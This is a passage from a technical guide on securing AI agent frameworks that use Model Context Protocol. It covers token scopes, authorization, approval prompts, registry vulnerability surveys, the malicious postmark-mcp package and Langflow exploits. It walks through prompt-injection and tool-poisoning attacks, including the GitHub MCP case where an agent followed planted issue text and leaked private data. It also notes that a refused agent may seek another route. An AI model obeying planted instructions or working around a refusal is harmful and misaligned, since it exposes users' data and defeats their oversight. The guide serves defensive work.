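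Acting with the user's authority suits most customer-facing applications, because an injection in one customer's session can't affect another customer's trip. However, an injected cancellation looks like the customer's own decision in the log. Developers often use their own key in a prototype, and if it is still there at launch, every visitor gets the developer's access. A shared account is the easiest option to run, but also the most dangerous if hijacked. Giving the agent its own identity makes sense for work that no user is waiting for, such as a nightly price check, and the identity's owner can revoke it without locking anyone out.

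None of the four produces a complete record on its own. The framework should log the customer, the agent and the tool call together, with an identifier that the service also logs, so that investigators can match the two records.

### Scopes and lifetimes

An access token is a string that a service accepts as proof of permission. It usually carries an expiry time and scopes, which are named permissions such as `bookings:read`. A token with only that scope does not allow anyone to cancel a booking, even if an attacker has deceived the model.

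A short token lifetime helps when someone copies a token from a log or from memory and tries to use it later. Even a ten-minute lifetime does little to stop an injected instruction, which uses the token while the session is running. A narrow scope helps in both cases.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes what happens when a thief gets a token with a scope like `files:*`, which covers every operation on files. The thief can perform the most damaging operations without triggering another request for permission. The owner may hesitate to revoke the token because every workflow that uses it would stop. The log is also less useful because a single all-purpose scope doesn't show what each request was for.

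The same guide lists relying on scopes alone as a common mistake. A scope like `bookings:write` permits changes to bookings but usually does not specify which ones, so the booking service still has to check that the booking belongs to the customer.

### Why a server should not forward a token

Suppose the assistant uses an MCP server for bookings, and that server calls a separate payment service. The assistant has already sent the booking server a token for the customer. The quickest way for the booking server to get its request accepted is to forward the same token to the payment service.

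A token normally specifies its audience, the service meant to accept it. Forwarding a booking token works only if the payment service accepts tokens meant for the booking server. Anyone who steals a booking token can then use it directly with the payment service, bypassing the booking server's checks and rate limits. If the payment service relies on those checks and charges the card for someone with no right to request the payment, it becomes a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

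Forwarding a token also makes the audit trail misleading. Kraishan (2026) points out in *Same Name, Different Server* that the receiving service's log attributes the action to the original token holder. An investigator reading the payment log would see the customer and might never learn that the booking server was involved.

The safe design uses two tokens. The booking server first checks that the incoming token names it as the audience. It then calls the payment service with a second token, which it gets from that service's authorization server (the system that signs users in and issues tokens). Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires this separation.

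A server can still become a confused deputy while obtaining the second token. Some MCP servers are proxies that use a single identity with an outside service for all their clients. The outside service may record that a user has approved the proxy and skip the consent screen next time. A malicious client that registers with the proxy could then benefit from consent the user gave to a different client. The specification therefore requires such a proxy to get the user's consent for each client before contacting the outside service.

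### What the MCP specification requires

The latest version of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification (2026), part of the July 28, 2026 release, makes authorization optional. Servers that support it over HTTP should follow rules based on OAuth 2.1. Local servers that communicate through standard input and output should instead take their credentials from the environment, meaning settings on the user's machine. The OAuth rules therefore don't protect a local server that holds a powerful, long-lived key.

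For a remote server, a typical sign-in works like this:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and tells the client where to find its authorization server and, ideally, which scopes the request needs.
2. The client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser and names the MCP server that the token is for. The user signs in and approves.
3. The authorization server returns a temporary code through the browser. The client exchanges the code for a token, using a secret it created at the start so that nobody who intercepts the code can do the same.
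4. The client attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server checks each time that the token is valid and names it as the audience.

The July version added a check to the third step. A client may use many authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one could try to trick the client into sending it a code issued by another. The client must now compare the sender's identity with the one it expected. Authorization servers are advised but not required to include their identity. If a server doesn't include it and hasn't advertised that it will, the client continues without the check. The maintainers expect to make the identity mandatory in a later version.

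The rules on scopes favor least privilege but leave two gaps. A client should request only the scopes that the server specifies for the current operation. If the server specifies none, the client requests every scope on the server's published list, so a server that publishes its full catalog will tend to receive overly powerful tokens. The second gap is that when a token lacks a needed scope, the client requests a new token with the missing scopes and all the scopes it requested before, so that it keeps its earlier permissions. By the end of a long task, the token may combine every permission the agent needed. A developer can avoid this by starting a new session with a fresh token for each task.

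Authorization servers should issue short-lived access tokens, but long tasks can outlast them. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the July version explains how clients can request refresh tokens, which they exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. A stolen refresh token can undo the benefit of a short lifetime, so clients must keep refresh tokens confidential. For clients that cannot store a secret securely, such as desktop applications, the authorization server must also replace the refresh token regularly.

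### The GitHub demonstration of May 2025

GitHub's MCP server, which combines all three parts of Willison's trifecta, also shows how a token can give an agent too much access. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner set up an account with one public repository and several private ones, and planted instructions in an issue on the public repository. The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues.

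The agent read the planted issue, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request on the public one. The leak included the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary.

The server's code had no bug. Heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server works through the user's account, which gives the agent access to the user's private data. Any agent connected this way was potentially exposed, whatever model it used, and GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server alone.

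Invariant Labs recommends limiting the agent to the repositories it needs, and proposes a rule that lets it work with only one repository per session. The company sells software that enforces such rules, and it argues that token permissions are often too rigid. For this task, though, a token limited to the Pacman repository would have been enough, because the model could not have opened anything private even if it had followed the planted instructions. The session rule is more useful to a developer who moves between public and private projects all day, although it blocks legitimate tasks that involve two repositories.

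By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each tool call. A user who had asked about public issues and then saw a request to read a private repository would have had good reason to refuse. Invariant Labs writes that many users choose "Always Allow" instead, but gives no figures.

### How many applications ask first

The tools page of the Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It also does not prescribe how an application should ask for approval. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, July 2026) reports how developers have handled these choices.

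The researchers ran 46 GitHub searches for phrases and code snippets typical of applications that connect to MCP servers. After they removed duplicates, very small projects and those with fewer than ten stars, 6,994 repositories remained. They then used GPT-5 to read selected files from each repository that was still available and separate applications from servers, development kits, documentation and unrelated projects. GPT-5 correctly classified 65 of the 68 repositories that the researchers had labeled by hand. The final set contained 1,723 applications.

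To classify the controls, the researchers studied 50 applications by hand and wrote definitions. GPT-5 mini then applied the definitions to the rest. It read up to 20 relevant files for each question and could answer "unsure". The researchers resolved most of the unsure cases themselves. In a check of 30 randomly chosen applications, 96.5% of the model's labels were correct.

| Control | Share of applications |
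|---|---|
| Logs at least part of its MCP activity | 90.8% |
| Lets the user switch tools or servers on and off | 77.2% |
| Requires approval before a tool runs | 37.2% |

The most common combination, in 40.0% of applications, was logging and switches without approval. Another 32.3% had all three controls. One in five had neither switches nor approval, so the model could call any connected tool and the user could at most check the logs afterward.

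Source code shows that a control exists but not how people use it. The study counts the application 5ire as requiring approval, but its users can choose to allow a tool permanently. The percentages also don't reflect how many people use each application, or whether its tools can do any harm. An application that only searches public documentation may not need approval, and one that runs its tools in a sandbox has a protection the study did not measure. About 31% of the sample were developer tools and infrastructure rather than assistants for end users. The study also left out closed-source products, which may behave differently.

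Missing approval steps matter more as agents go beyond reading data and start changing it. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) classified 177,436 tools from public MCP servers. Tools that change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of usage in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Usage was measured by package downloads, which were available for only about a fifth of the servers and don't show whether an agent ever called the tool. Majeed and colleagues cite this change as a shift to high-stakes tools, but Stein found that most of these tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, although financial transactions were a fast-growing exception.

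### Approving by habit

An approval prompt works best against a call that is plainly out of place, such as a request to read a private repository. It works less well against an expected call with one changed argument. A customer who has asked for a hotel in Lisbon may well approve a booking at the wrong hotel.

Even a careful reviewer makes mistakes. As a hypothetical example, suppose a reviewer misses 5% of harmful requests and that each miss is independent of the others. If 20 harmful requests arrive, the probability that at least one gets through is

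$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

If narrower permissions block 15 of the 20 before anyone sees them, the probability of at least one miss falls to $1 - 0.95^{5} \approx 23\%$. This formula assumes that misses are independent, which they probably are not. A tired reviewer may approve several in a row, which makes a record with no misses more likely than the formula gives but also means more misses when any occur.

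Some evidence suggests that reviewers' attention declines over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval rates for human-written changes in the same repositories fell over the same period, and the agents' changes did not get smaller. These results are consistent with people approving out of habit, but the reviewers may also have learned which changes were safe, and a higher approval rate doesn't prove that they missed more defects. Reviewing code is also slower and more deliberate than answering a permission prompt, so the results may not apply to such prompts.

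*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31, the approval prompt lacked information the user needed. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. Because the sample includes only cases where something went wrong, it can't show how often automatic approval is harmless.

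Users who turn off approval prompts may still supervise the agent. Usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) show that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, enabled automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have replaced approving each step with watching the work. This is reasonable when a developer can undo a bad edit, but a user needs to catch a bad payment before the agent makes it.

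### Risk tiers and standing policies

The obvious remedy is to ask less often and save the user's attention for calls that deserve it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Their permission decisions already depended on an action's risk and scope, whether it fit the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. Risk tiers build some of that judgment into the application. For the travel assistant, they might be:

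| Kind of action | Example | What the framework does |
|---|---|---|
| Reads public information | Search for hotels | Runs it and logs it |
| Easy to undo | Add a hotel to a shortlist | Runs it, logs it and offers an undo button |
| Costly or hard to undo | Pay for a non-refundable room | Asks, showing the hotel, dates and price |
| Never part of the job | Change another customer's booking | Does not offer the tool |

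The application's developers should assign the tiers. An MCP server can attach annotations describing how a tool behaves, but the specification requires clients to treat these as untrusted unless they trust the server. The tier may also depend on the arguments, since the same booking tool can reserve a refundable room or an expensive non-refundable one. Ordinary code can choose the tier using the price and terms from the booking service.

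A standing policy decides a whole class of requests in advance. A customer might allow the assistant to spend up to €200 a night on hotels in Lisbon until Friday, and the framework would enforce those limits without asking again.

Users may not be good at writing such policies. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. It compared approval of each action, automated review by a model, and policies that the users wrote about acceptable consequences. The users' policies blocked less overreach than either alternative. Approval prompts also performed poorly, because people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when asked. The experiment did not settle whether policies written and tested by a security team would do better, but it is a reason to give users a few well-tested options with spending limits and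 expiry dates instead of having them write policies from scratch.

Salerno and colleagues also advise against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. A framework that stops asking after ten approvals could turn a tired user's habit into a permanent permission. They also recommend telling users whether an action is reversible and letting them reject either a single action or the whole approach. If users can reject only the single action, an agent that is refused one way of deleting a file may look for another.

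When a call needs approval, ordinary code should build the prompt from the actual arguments, because an injection could distort a summary written by the model. The approval should cover only those arguments, so that a change of hotel or price requires new approval. The July version of MCP also lets a server pause a call and request confirmation. In the MCP release post, the database company Supabase gives the examples of confirming the cost of a new project and confirming a query that would delete data. But the server receives only the client's reply, which doesn't show whether a person or a program gave it, so the server still has to enforce its own limits on what the token's holder may do.

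## Vetting third-party tools

Suppose the travel assistant's developers add a currency converter that a stranger has published as a local MCP server. The converter's code runs on the assistant's machine, usually with access to the same files, network connections and environment variables as the account that started it. Its tool descriptions also enter the model's context, next to those of the booking tool. A remote converter would run no code on the assistant's machine, but its descriptions would still enter the model's context.

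Some servers require far more access than their job suggests. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li et al., 2025) describes two problems found while setting up servers for a survey. An Apple Notes server required access to the whole disk, and a game engine server had automatic approval turned on for sensitive operations. The scanner used in the survey missed both problems because it read only the tool descriptions, not the code.

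### Tool poisoning

Tool poisoning means hiding instructions to the model in a tool's description. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang et al., 2026) explains that hosts normally pass these descriptions to the model unchecked. A poisoned description is an indirect prompt injection that can affect any conversation where the tool is available, even if the model never calls it. For example, the converter's description could tell the model to include the customer's passport number in every conversion request, or to use the booking tool differently.

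Some defenses against injection work poorly against poisoned tool descriptions. A framework can tell the model to ignore instructions in a web page, but the model needs the instructions in a tool description to know when and how to use the tool. In an earlier benchmark that Huang and colleagues cite, poisoned descriptions succeeded up to 72.8% of the time, and each of the 20 agents refused fewer than 3% of the attacks. These rates are out of date because the agents used models such as o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

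In March 2026, Huang and colleagues reported testing whether client applications detect poisoned tool descriptions. They tried four attacks on seven applications, which Majeed and colleagues list as Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Cursor, Cline, Continue, Gemini CLI and Langflow. Five of the seven passed descriptions to the model without checking them. Claude Desktop and Cline asked for approval and displayed every argument, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones, so stolen data could be out of view. Cline and Claude Code showed tool descriptions on their setup pages, which few people are likely to revisit.

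Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their results support only part of this, because they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every application except Gemini CLI and so could compare clients but not models. Still, a developer can easily fix the approval screen by wrapping long arguments so that the whole value is visible.

A separate scanner can check descriptions before installation, but in an early test reported in *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), the open-source scanner mcp-scan caught only four of 120 deliberately malicious servers, and all four had poisoned descriptions. The paper also notes that mcp-scan has to start a server to inspect it, so any malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes. Such scans should therefore run in a sandbox that contains no real credentials.

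### The September 2026 registry census

Kraishan used a scanner to count known weaknesses in public MCP servers and also measured how often the scanner was wrong. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of the 21,643 servers listed in the public MCP registry in August 2026, and the scanner searched it for 31 text patterns in eight classes of weakness. It flagged 15.2% of the servers it searched for at least one weakness and 11.1% for a serious one.

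A pattern can match harmless code, so Kraishan had one person check 414 items by hand. These were 294 findings, 42 from each class that had any, and 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing. Precision is the share of findings that turned out to be real. Multiplying the share of servers flagged by the precision gives a better estimate of how common a weakness is:

$$9.57\% \times 0.71 \approx 6.8\%$$

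for unauthenticated network exposure. This class covers servers that accept connections from any network, let any website contact them, or have authentication turned off.

| Weakness | Servers flagged | Share flagged | Precision | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthenticated network exposure | 1,373 | 9.57% | 0.71 | 6.83% |
| Dependency without a fixed version | 425 | 2.96% | 0.93 | 2.75% |
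| Unchecked web requests (SSRF) | 191 | 1.33% | 0.71 | 0.95% |
| Command or code injection | 152 | 1.06% | 0.17 | 0.18% |
| Overly broad permissions | 127 | 0.88% | 0.24 | 0.21% |
| Insecure handling of secrets | 99 | 0.69% | 0.38 | 0.26% |
| Forwarded tokens | 98 | 0.68% | 0.79 | 0.54% |
| Tool poisoning | 0 | 0% | – | – |

The correction changes the order as well as the size of the numbers. Command injection drops from fourth place to last among the weaknesses found, because a text pattern can find code that runs a command but cannot tell whether an outsider's text reaches it. (The census's conclusion says that one server in nine has unauthenticated exposure. That is the rate for any serious finding, and the rate for exposure is about one in ten.)

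Kraishan treats the corrected shares as lower bounds because they leave out flaws the scanner missed, and it may have missed many. Two of the 120 unflagged files checked contained a real flaw, in both cases a forwarded token. The scanner passed more than 244,000 files, so if those 120 were typical, it missed flaws in about 4,000. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they cast doubt on the 0.54% figure for forwarded tokens.

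The scanner found no tool poisoning, but it could check only the 4,238 of 13,051 repositories where it was able to extract tool definitions from the source code. It would also miss instructions in disguised wording. The census is good evidence that blatant poisoning is rare in the public registry, but it can't rule out a careful attack on a particular company.

### Servers that change after approval

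A server can pass every check and become harmful later, which security researchers call a rug pull. An update can change a local server's code, and the operator of a remote server can change its behavior at any time without the user installing anything.

Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Of these, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or network addresses, and 40.6% had made at least one silent change, in which the description or destination changed but the identifiers stayed the same. In 370 servers (4.2%), the remote address moved to a different host under the same registered name. The protocol does not notify users when this happens.

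Most of these changes are probably innocent. Any edit to a description counts as silent, even a corrected typo, and companies move to new hosts for ordinary reasons. Kraishan does not claim that any of the 370 moves was malicious, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also doesn't store tool definitions, so the census could not measure changes to the descriptions that models read.

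Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a serious finding. Kraishan attributes both the silent changes and the serious findings to careless maintenance. If so, frequent unexplained changes would be a useful warning sign for someone who can't read the code.

### Why popularity is a weak guide

People often choose a server by its GitHub stars. The census found almost no correlation between a server's stars and its number of findings. When Kraishan sorted the servers into ten groups by popularity, the most popular group had the lowest rate of serious findings (7.5%) and the second least popular had the highest (18.6%), but the groups in between followed no clear order.

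For servers of equal size and age, the odds of a serious finding were about one-fifth as high with 1,000 stars as with none. But popular servers tend to be larger, and larger servers had more findings, which mostly cancels the advantage. Some of this size effect may be false alarms, because a longer program gives the scanner's patterns more chances to match by accident. Stars also don't help in choosing among the half of scanned servers that had none.

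Verification badges are little better than stars as evidence of security. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* compared 9,695 servers and found that verified ones averaged nearly as many security issues as unverified ones. Stars and badges can suggest that a project has users or an identifiable owner, but they don't show that anyone has reviewed the version a team is about to install.

### Why the surveys disagree

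Published estimates of the share of MCP servers that are vulnerable range from 7% to 97%, mostly because researchers chose different servers and counted different things as flaws.

Hasan and colleagues collected 1,899 servers, dropped those with fewer than ten stars, and scanned the remaining 583. They found a vulnerability in 42, or 7.2%, though this figure is often cited as a share of all 1,899. Half of the 42 had exposed credentials. They also checked for tool poisoning with mcp-scan, which ran successfully on only 73 servers and found possible cases in four, or 5.5%. With so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. That range is still well above the census's zero, but the census searched source code for known wording, whereas mcp-scan read the descriptions that running servers returned.

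In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) report 253 vulnerabilities in 118 MCP servers, a finding that news sites covered in October 2026. They ran each server's tools with hostile arguments and checked whether the tools behaved as described. For instance, a tool described as opening files only in one folder should reject a path that leads elsewhere. The tests produced 508 candidate bugs. Manual review removed 103 false positives and 152 duplicates, which left 253 in 343 tools.

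| Survey | Servers tested | Method | Servers with a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 583 | General code scanner | 7.2% |
| Kraishan | 14,353 | Text patterns | 15.2%, or 11.1% for serious findings |
| Ananto and colleagues | 273 | Hostile inputs, then manual review | 43.2% |

The 43.2% applies only to servers that Ananto and colleagues could run. They started with 1,404 repositories that offered tools, and most of these failed to build, crashed or needed an account. The kinds of flaw they found also differ from those in Kraishan's census. In 115 of the 253 bugs, the largest group, a tool returned hostile text without making it safe to display. Another 64 let a caller reach files outside the permitted folder, and 58 let a caller write misleading entries in a log. The census had no class for any of these. Only ten bugs (seven SSRF flaws and three command injections) clearly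 match a class it searched for.

Analyzers give different results even on the same servers. When Ananto and colleagues ran other analyzers on their 273 servers, Cisco's scanner flagged 46, the code analyzer CodeQL flagged 95, and a review by the model Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 119. Of the 273 servers, 206 were flagged by at least one method.

Chen, An and colleagues (2026) report the highest figure in *Rethinking MCP Security*, with existing scanners labelling 96.89% of servers risky. They checked a sample of the alerts by hand and found that fewer than half were real. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* describes a similar problem with an AI reviewer, which reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second pass by the same model kept just over 15,000. A different model then examined a random sample of 2,287 and agreed with only 438. No human had reviewed the findings at that stage.

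*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) found that 91.8% of the live, internet-facing servers tested had no OAuth, far more than the census's 9.57% for unauthenticated exposure. The two figures measure different things, because a server without OAuth may still require an API key. A server that serves only public data may not need a login.

These percentages are most useful for showing that unauthenticated exposure and unpinned dependencies are common and fairly easy to check for. Command injection is harder to check, because someone has to trace the data to confirm a scanner's report. A team can't use the percentages to judge the risk of a particular server.

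### The postmark-mcp server

The best-documented malicious server is postmark-mcp, a package on npm, the public index from which most JavaScript developers install code. It let an AI assistant send email through Postmark, a commercial email service, but its publisher had no connection with the company. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the publisher copied code from Postmark's official repository and released it on npm under the same name. Postmark confirmed that it had not published an MCP server on npm before the incident.

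Versions up to 1.0.15 worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that secretly copied every outgoing email to the publisher, potentially including password resets and invoices. The model could not detect this because the added recipient did not appear in the tool's description, arguments or result.

The postmark-mcp package was harmless for two days before it turned malicious, according to the dates in ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025). The package was uploaded on September 15, 2025, and the malicious version, 1.0.16, was released on September 17. These dates do not fit Koi's account of the package as a tool that earns trust over a long period before it turns malicious.

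Nobody knows how many people the attack affected. Koi estimates that 300 organizations were sending between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day, based on 1,500 weekly downloads and a guess that 20% were in active use. This estimate is rough because the package was on npm for only about ten days.

The publisher deleted the package from npm by September 25, after Koi asked for an explanation. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, appeared the next day. Installed copies kept running after the deletion and there was no repaired version, so users had to uninstall the package, replace any credentials that had passed through their email, and search their email logs for the extra recipient.

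Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* also advises blocking the publisher's domain on the company network. That would not have stopped the copying, because the server passed the hidden recipient to Postmark, which delivered the email from its own machines. A sandbox that allowed connections only to Postmark would have failed for the same reason.

### A vetting procedure

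The postmark-mcp case is a useful test of the usual checks, because some of them would have missed it completely.

| Check | What it can catch | Would it have caught postmark-mcp? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the publisher | Impersonation | Yes, from the first version |
| Review the source | Harmful code and careless flaws | Only in version 1.0.16 or later |
| Pin the version | Harmful updates | Yes, if pinned at 1.0.15 or earlier |
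| Hash the tool descriptions | Descriptions rewritten after approval | No |
| Require new approval after changes | Any change that triggers a review | Only if someone read the new code |
| Use a private registry | Packages nobody has approved | Yes, if admission required a publisher check |

#### Publisher and source

A reviewer can confirm the publisher in a few minutes by following the link to the package from the service's own documentation, rather than searching the package index by name. A matching name or a copy of the official code does not prove that a package is official, since postmark-mcp had both.

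Reviewers should check the source code for the addresses the server contacts, the files and credentials it reads, and the commands it runs. In a small server like postmark-mcp, a reviewer who compared version 1.0.16 with 1.0.15 would have found one suspicious line. A reviewer who saw only 1.0.15 would have found nothing wrong, so approval should cover a single version rather than the whole project.

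The reviewer also has to consider the tools together, because tools that look reasonable alone can be dangerous in combination. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li et al., 2026) describes a server whose command tool tries to block dangerous commands by checking only their text. The server's file tool can write a script that the command tool will then run without inspecting its contents. The paper's analyzer produced 27,123 reports on 10,121 servers, and 31% of the reports involved combinations of tools. Most of the reports are unconfirmed, but when the researchers tested 20 of the combinations from a sample of 100 servers, 19 worked.

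Some servers run code that is not in their package. SecurityBrief reports that the security company Island found 32 servers matching a pattern in which the program downloads content and then executes it. Reading the source or pinning the version can't establish what such a server will run later, because the downloaded content can change. A cautious team would reject such a server unless it had a very good reason to accept it.

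#### Pinned versions

Pinning means installing one exact version and refusing updates until someone approves them. The team should also record a cryptographic hash of the package and pin the packages it depends on, usually through a lock file. If the dependencies are not pinned, a harmful update to one of them can arrive even though the server's version has not changed.

Pinning keeps whatever version the team installed, even a malicious one. Anyone who first installed postmark-mcp after September 17 and pinned the latest version would have kept the malicious code. A waiting period for new releases helps with this. The package disappeared from npm about eight days after version 1.0.16 came out, so a rule against installing releases less than two weeks old would have kept that version out. The rule needs an exception for urgent security fixes, or it will leave known flaws unpatched.

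#### Hashes of tool descriptions

A framework can detect a rewritten description by storing a hash when someone approves the server and comparing it each time the server lists its tools:

```python
import hashlib
import json

def hash_tools(tools):
    ordered = sorted(tools, key=lambda tool: tool["name"])
    text = json.dumps(ordered, sort_keys=True, separators=(",", ":"))
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()
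```

The hash covers each tool's complete definition, including the schema, because an attacker can hide instructions in a parameter's description. If the hash changes, the framework should withhold the server's tools from the model until someone reviews the change. Someone also has to read the original descriptions, since a matching hash shows only that the text hasn't changed.

In postmark-mcp, the harmful line was in the code that sends email. Snyk found no other notable difference between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18, so a hash of the tool descriptions would have stayed the same.

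Remote servers are harder to vet because the user has no package to pin. Kraishan recommends that clients record a server's host on first use and alert the user if it changes, a method called trust on first use. Together with a hash of the tool descriptions, this would detect a redirected address or a newly poisoned tool. Neither check would detect an operator changing the code behind the same address to copy every email. A team that uses a remote server is relying on its operator, and should give the server only the data and permissions the team would be willing to see misused.

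#### Renewed approval

A tool should require approval again whenever its version, host or description changes. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) extends this requirement to changes in the host application's configuration, such as those an imported file or a special link can trigger, because the configuration determines which servers the application trusts.

Servers change so often that users asked to approve every change would soon do so out of habit. A security team can review the changes once for everyone and see exactly what differs from the approved version. Kraishan proposes that the public registry store tool definitions, publish a machine-readable comparison between versions, and treat a new host as a change that needs fresh consent.

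#### Private registries

A private registry is an organization's own list of approved servers, ideally with copies of the approved packages. Employees can install only from this registry, so the organization can apply the other checks in one place, which is much easier than policing the public registries. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) counted 67,057 servers across the registries it examined in mid-2025.

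The protection a registry offers depends on its admission rule. A registry that automatically copied each new npm release would have distributed postmark-mcp to the whole company, while one that required a link from the vendor's documentation would have rejected it at version 1.0.0. Checking the publisher would not stop a hijacked release of a genuine package, as in the LiteLLM compromise, but a waiting period might.

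The registry should also record who has installed each version. When Koi exposed postmark-mcp, a company with such a record could have found and removed every copy the same day, while others had to search their developers' machines.

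## Protecting the framework itself

The postmark-mcp server could copy emails because they passed through it, and far more passes through a framework. An attacker who takes over a remote currency converter sees the amounts that customers convert, but one who takes over the travel assistant's framework can read every conversation, control what the model reads and what the customer sees, and use the booking and payment services without involving the model.

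The framework also runs most of the safeguards described in the earlier sections. Argument checks, data-flow policies, approval prompts and hashes of tool descriptions usually run in the same process, so an attacker who controls that process can turn them off. Limits that another system enforces, such as a token's scope or a firewall rule, still apply.

### What an attacker can reach

In the table below, "observed" means an attacker did it to a real server or a decoy. "Laboratory" means researchers did it on a test installation, and "inferred" means it follows from the access an attacker would have.

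| Asset | What an attacker can do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Keys for models, databases and other services | Copy them | Observed |
| Computing power | Mine cryptocurrency or attack other networks | Observed |
| Logs | Stop the machine from recording new events | Observed |
| Other machines | Scan them and log in to them | Observed |
| Answers shown to other users | Replace them | Laboratory |
| What users type or upload | Copy it | Laboratory for users' API keys, inferred for the rest |
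| The list of tools | Read it, add tools or redirect them | Laboratory for reading, inferred for changes |
| Prompts | Copy or rewrite them | Inferred |
| Stored conversations and memory | Read them, or plant text for later sessions | Inferred |
| Connected agents | Send them false requests and results | Inferred |

The best observations come from VulnCheck, a security company that put real, vulnerable Langflow servers online as decoys. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) describes two of the attackers. One broke into a decoy on May 20, 2026, eight days after VulnCheck set it up, and ten days later ran a program that gathered the machine's credentials in about 20 seconds and sent them to an outside server. The other got in during April and started mining cryptocurrency in late May. In June this attacker turned off the Linux audit service, which records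 activity on the machine, then searched for more targets and logged in to another computer.

Attackers also add Langflow servers to botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines. In one attack that Trend Micro traced, the attackers started with a list of publicly reachable Langflow servers and ended by installing the Flodrix botnet. Akamai points out that AI servers are attractive for botnets because they tend to have plenty of computing power and bandwidth, and teams often set up experimental ones without isolating them from the rest of the network.

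The laboratory evidence of how these attacks affect users comes mainly from Liu and colleagues, who installed applications on their own machines to avoid disturbing the public versions. They used a prompt to run code on the server, then edited the application's main file. In one experiment, an application that should have described an uploaded table answered "I don't know!" instead. The change affected everyone who used the application, whereas a typical prompt injection affects one conversation.

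In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues changed an application that asks users for their own API keys so that it saved a copy of each key. The application otherwise worked normally, so users would have had no reason to be suspicious. They expect the same method to work for prompts and uploaded files.

An attacker who can rewrite the list of tools could point a trusted tool's name at a different server. An attacker who plants a note in the assistant's memory might keep some influence even after the owner removes the malware and replaces the keys. Other agents may also obey a hijacked framework because its requests carry the usual credentials. These consequences are plausible, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for key theft and cryptocurrency mining.

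### Open control interfaces

Langflow users build an agent by connecting blocks on a screen, and some blocks contain Python. Anyone who can edit an agent can therefore run code on the server, so the server's security depends heavily on who can reach the editor. Before 2026, Reiter and colleagues knew of only one Langflow flaw that attackers had used. Their list had grown to 12 by August, and by September attackers were using another, CVE-2026-0768.

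CVE-2026-0768 is a flaw in the Langflow endpoint that checks whether a block's Python is valid. The endpoint ran submitted code without properly checking it and accepted requests from people who had not signed in. According to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), the code runs as root, the account with full control of the machine. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) reports more than 360 attempts against VulnCheck's decoys in the UK. The attackers were looking for environment variables, secret keys and remote login access.

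The same endpoint has appeared in at least four vulnerability records. Liu and colleagues reported it as CVE-2023-40977, and BeyondMachines describes CVE-2025-3248 at the same endpoint. CVE-2026-0768 and CVE-2026-9198 followed, the latter published in July by IBM (2026), which owns Langflow. In CVE-2026-9198, an attacker could use Langflow's automatic login to become an administrator and then make the endpoint run code. Requiring a login at the endpoint would not have prevented this attack while the server automatically logged in anyone who sent a request.

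Langflow's automatic login saves developers from typing a password on their own laptops, but on a public server it makes every visitor an administrator. It was on by default, even though Langflow describes it as a setting that "should only be used in development environments". IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026) reports that each token issued this way lasted 365 days. Langflow also accepted requests from any website, so a page that a user visited might have obtained a token. A firewall would not reliably prevent this, since the request would come from the user's own browser.

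IBM told users to upgrade to version 1.10.1, but the problem came back in October as CVE-2026-93680. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) explains that the earlier fixes shortened the token's life but still let anonymous visitors get a session. Version 1.13.0, released on October 22, turned automatic login off by default.

These are some of the main Langflow flaws of 2026:

| Flaw | Cause | Versions affected | Attacks |
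|---|---|---|---|
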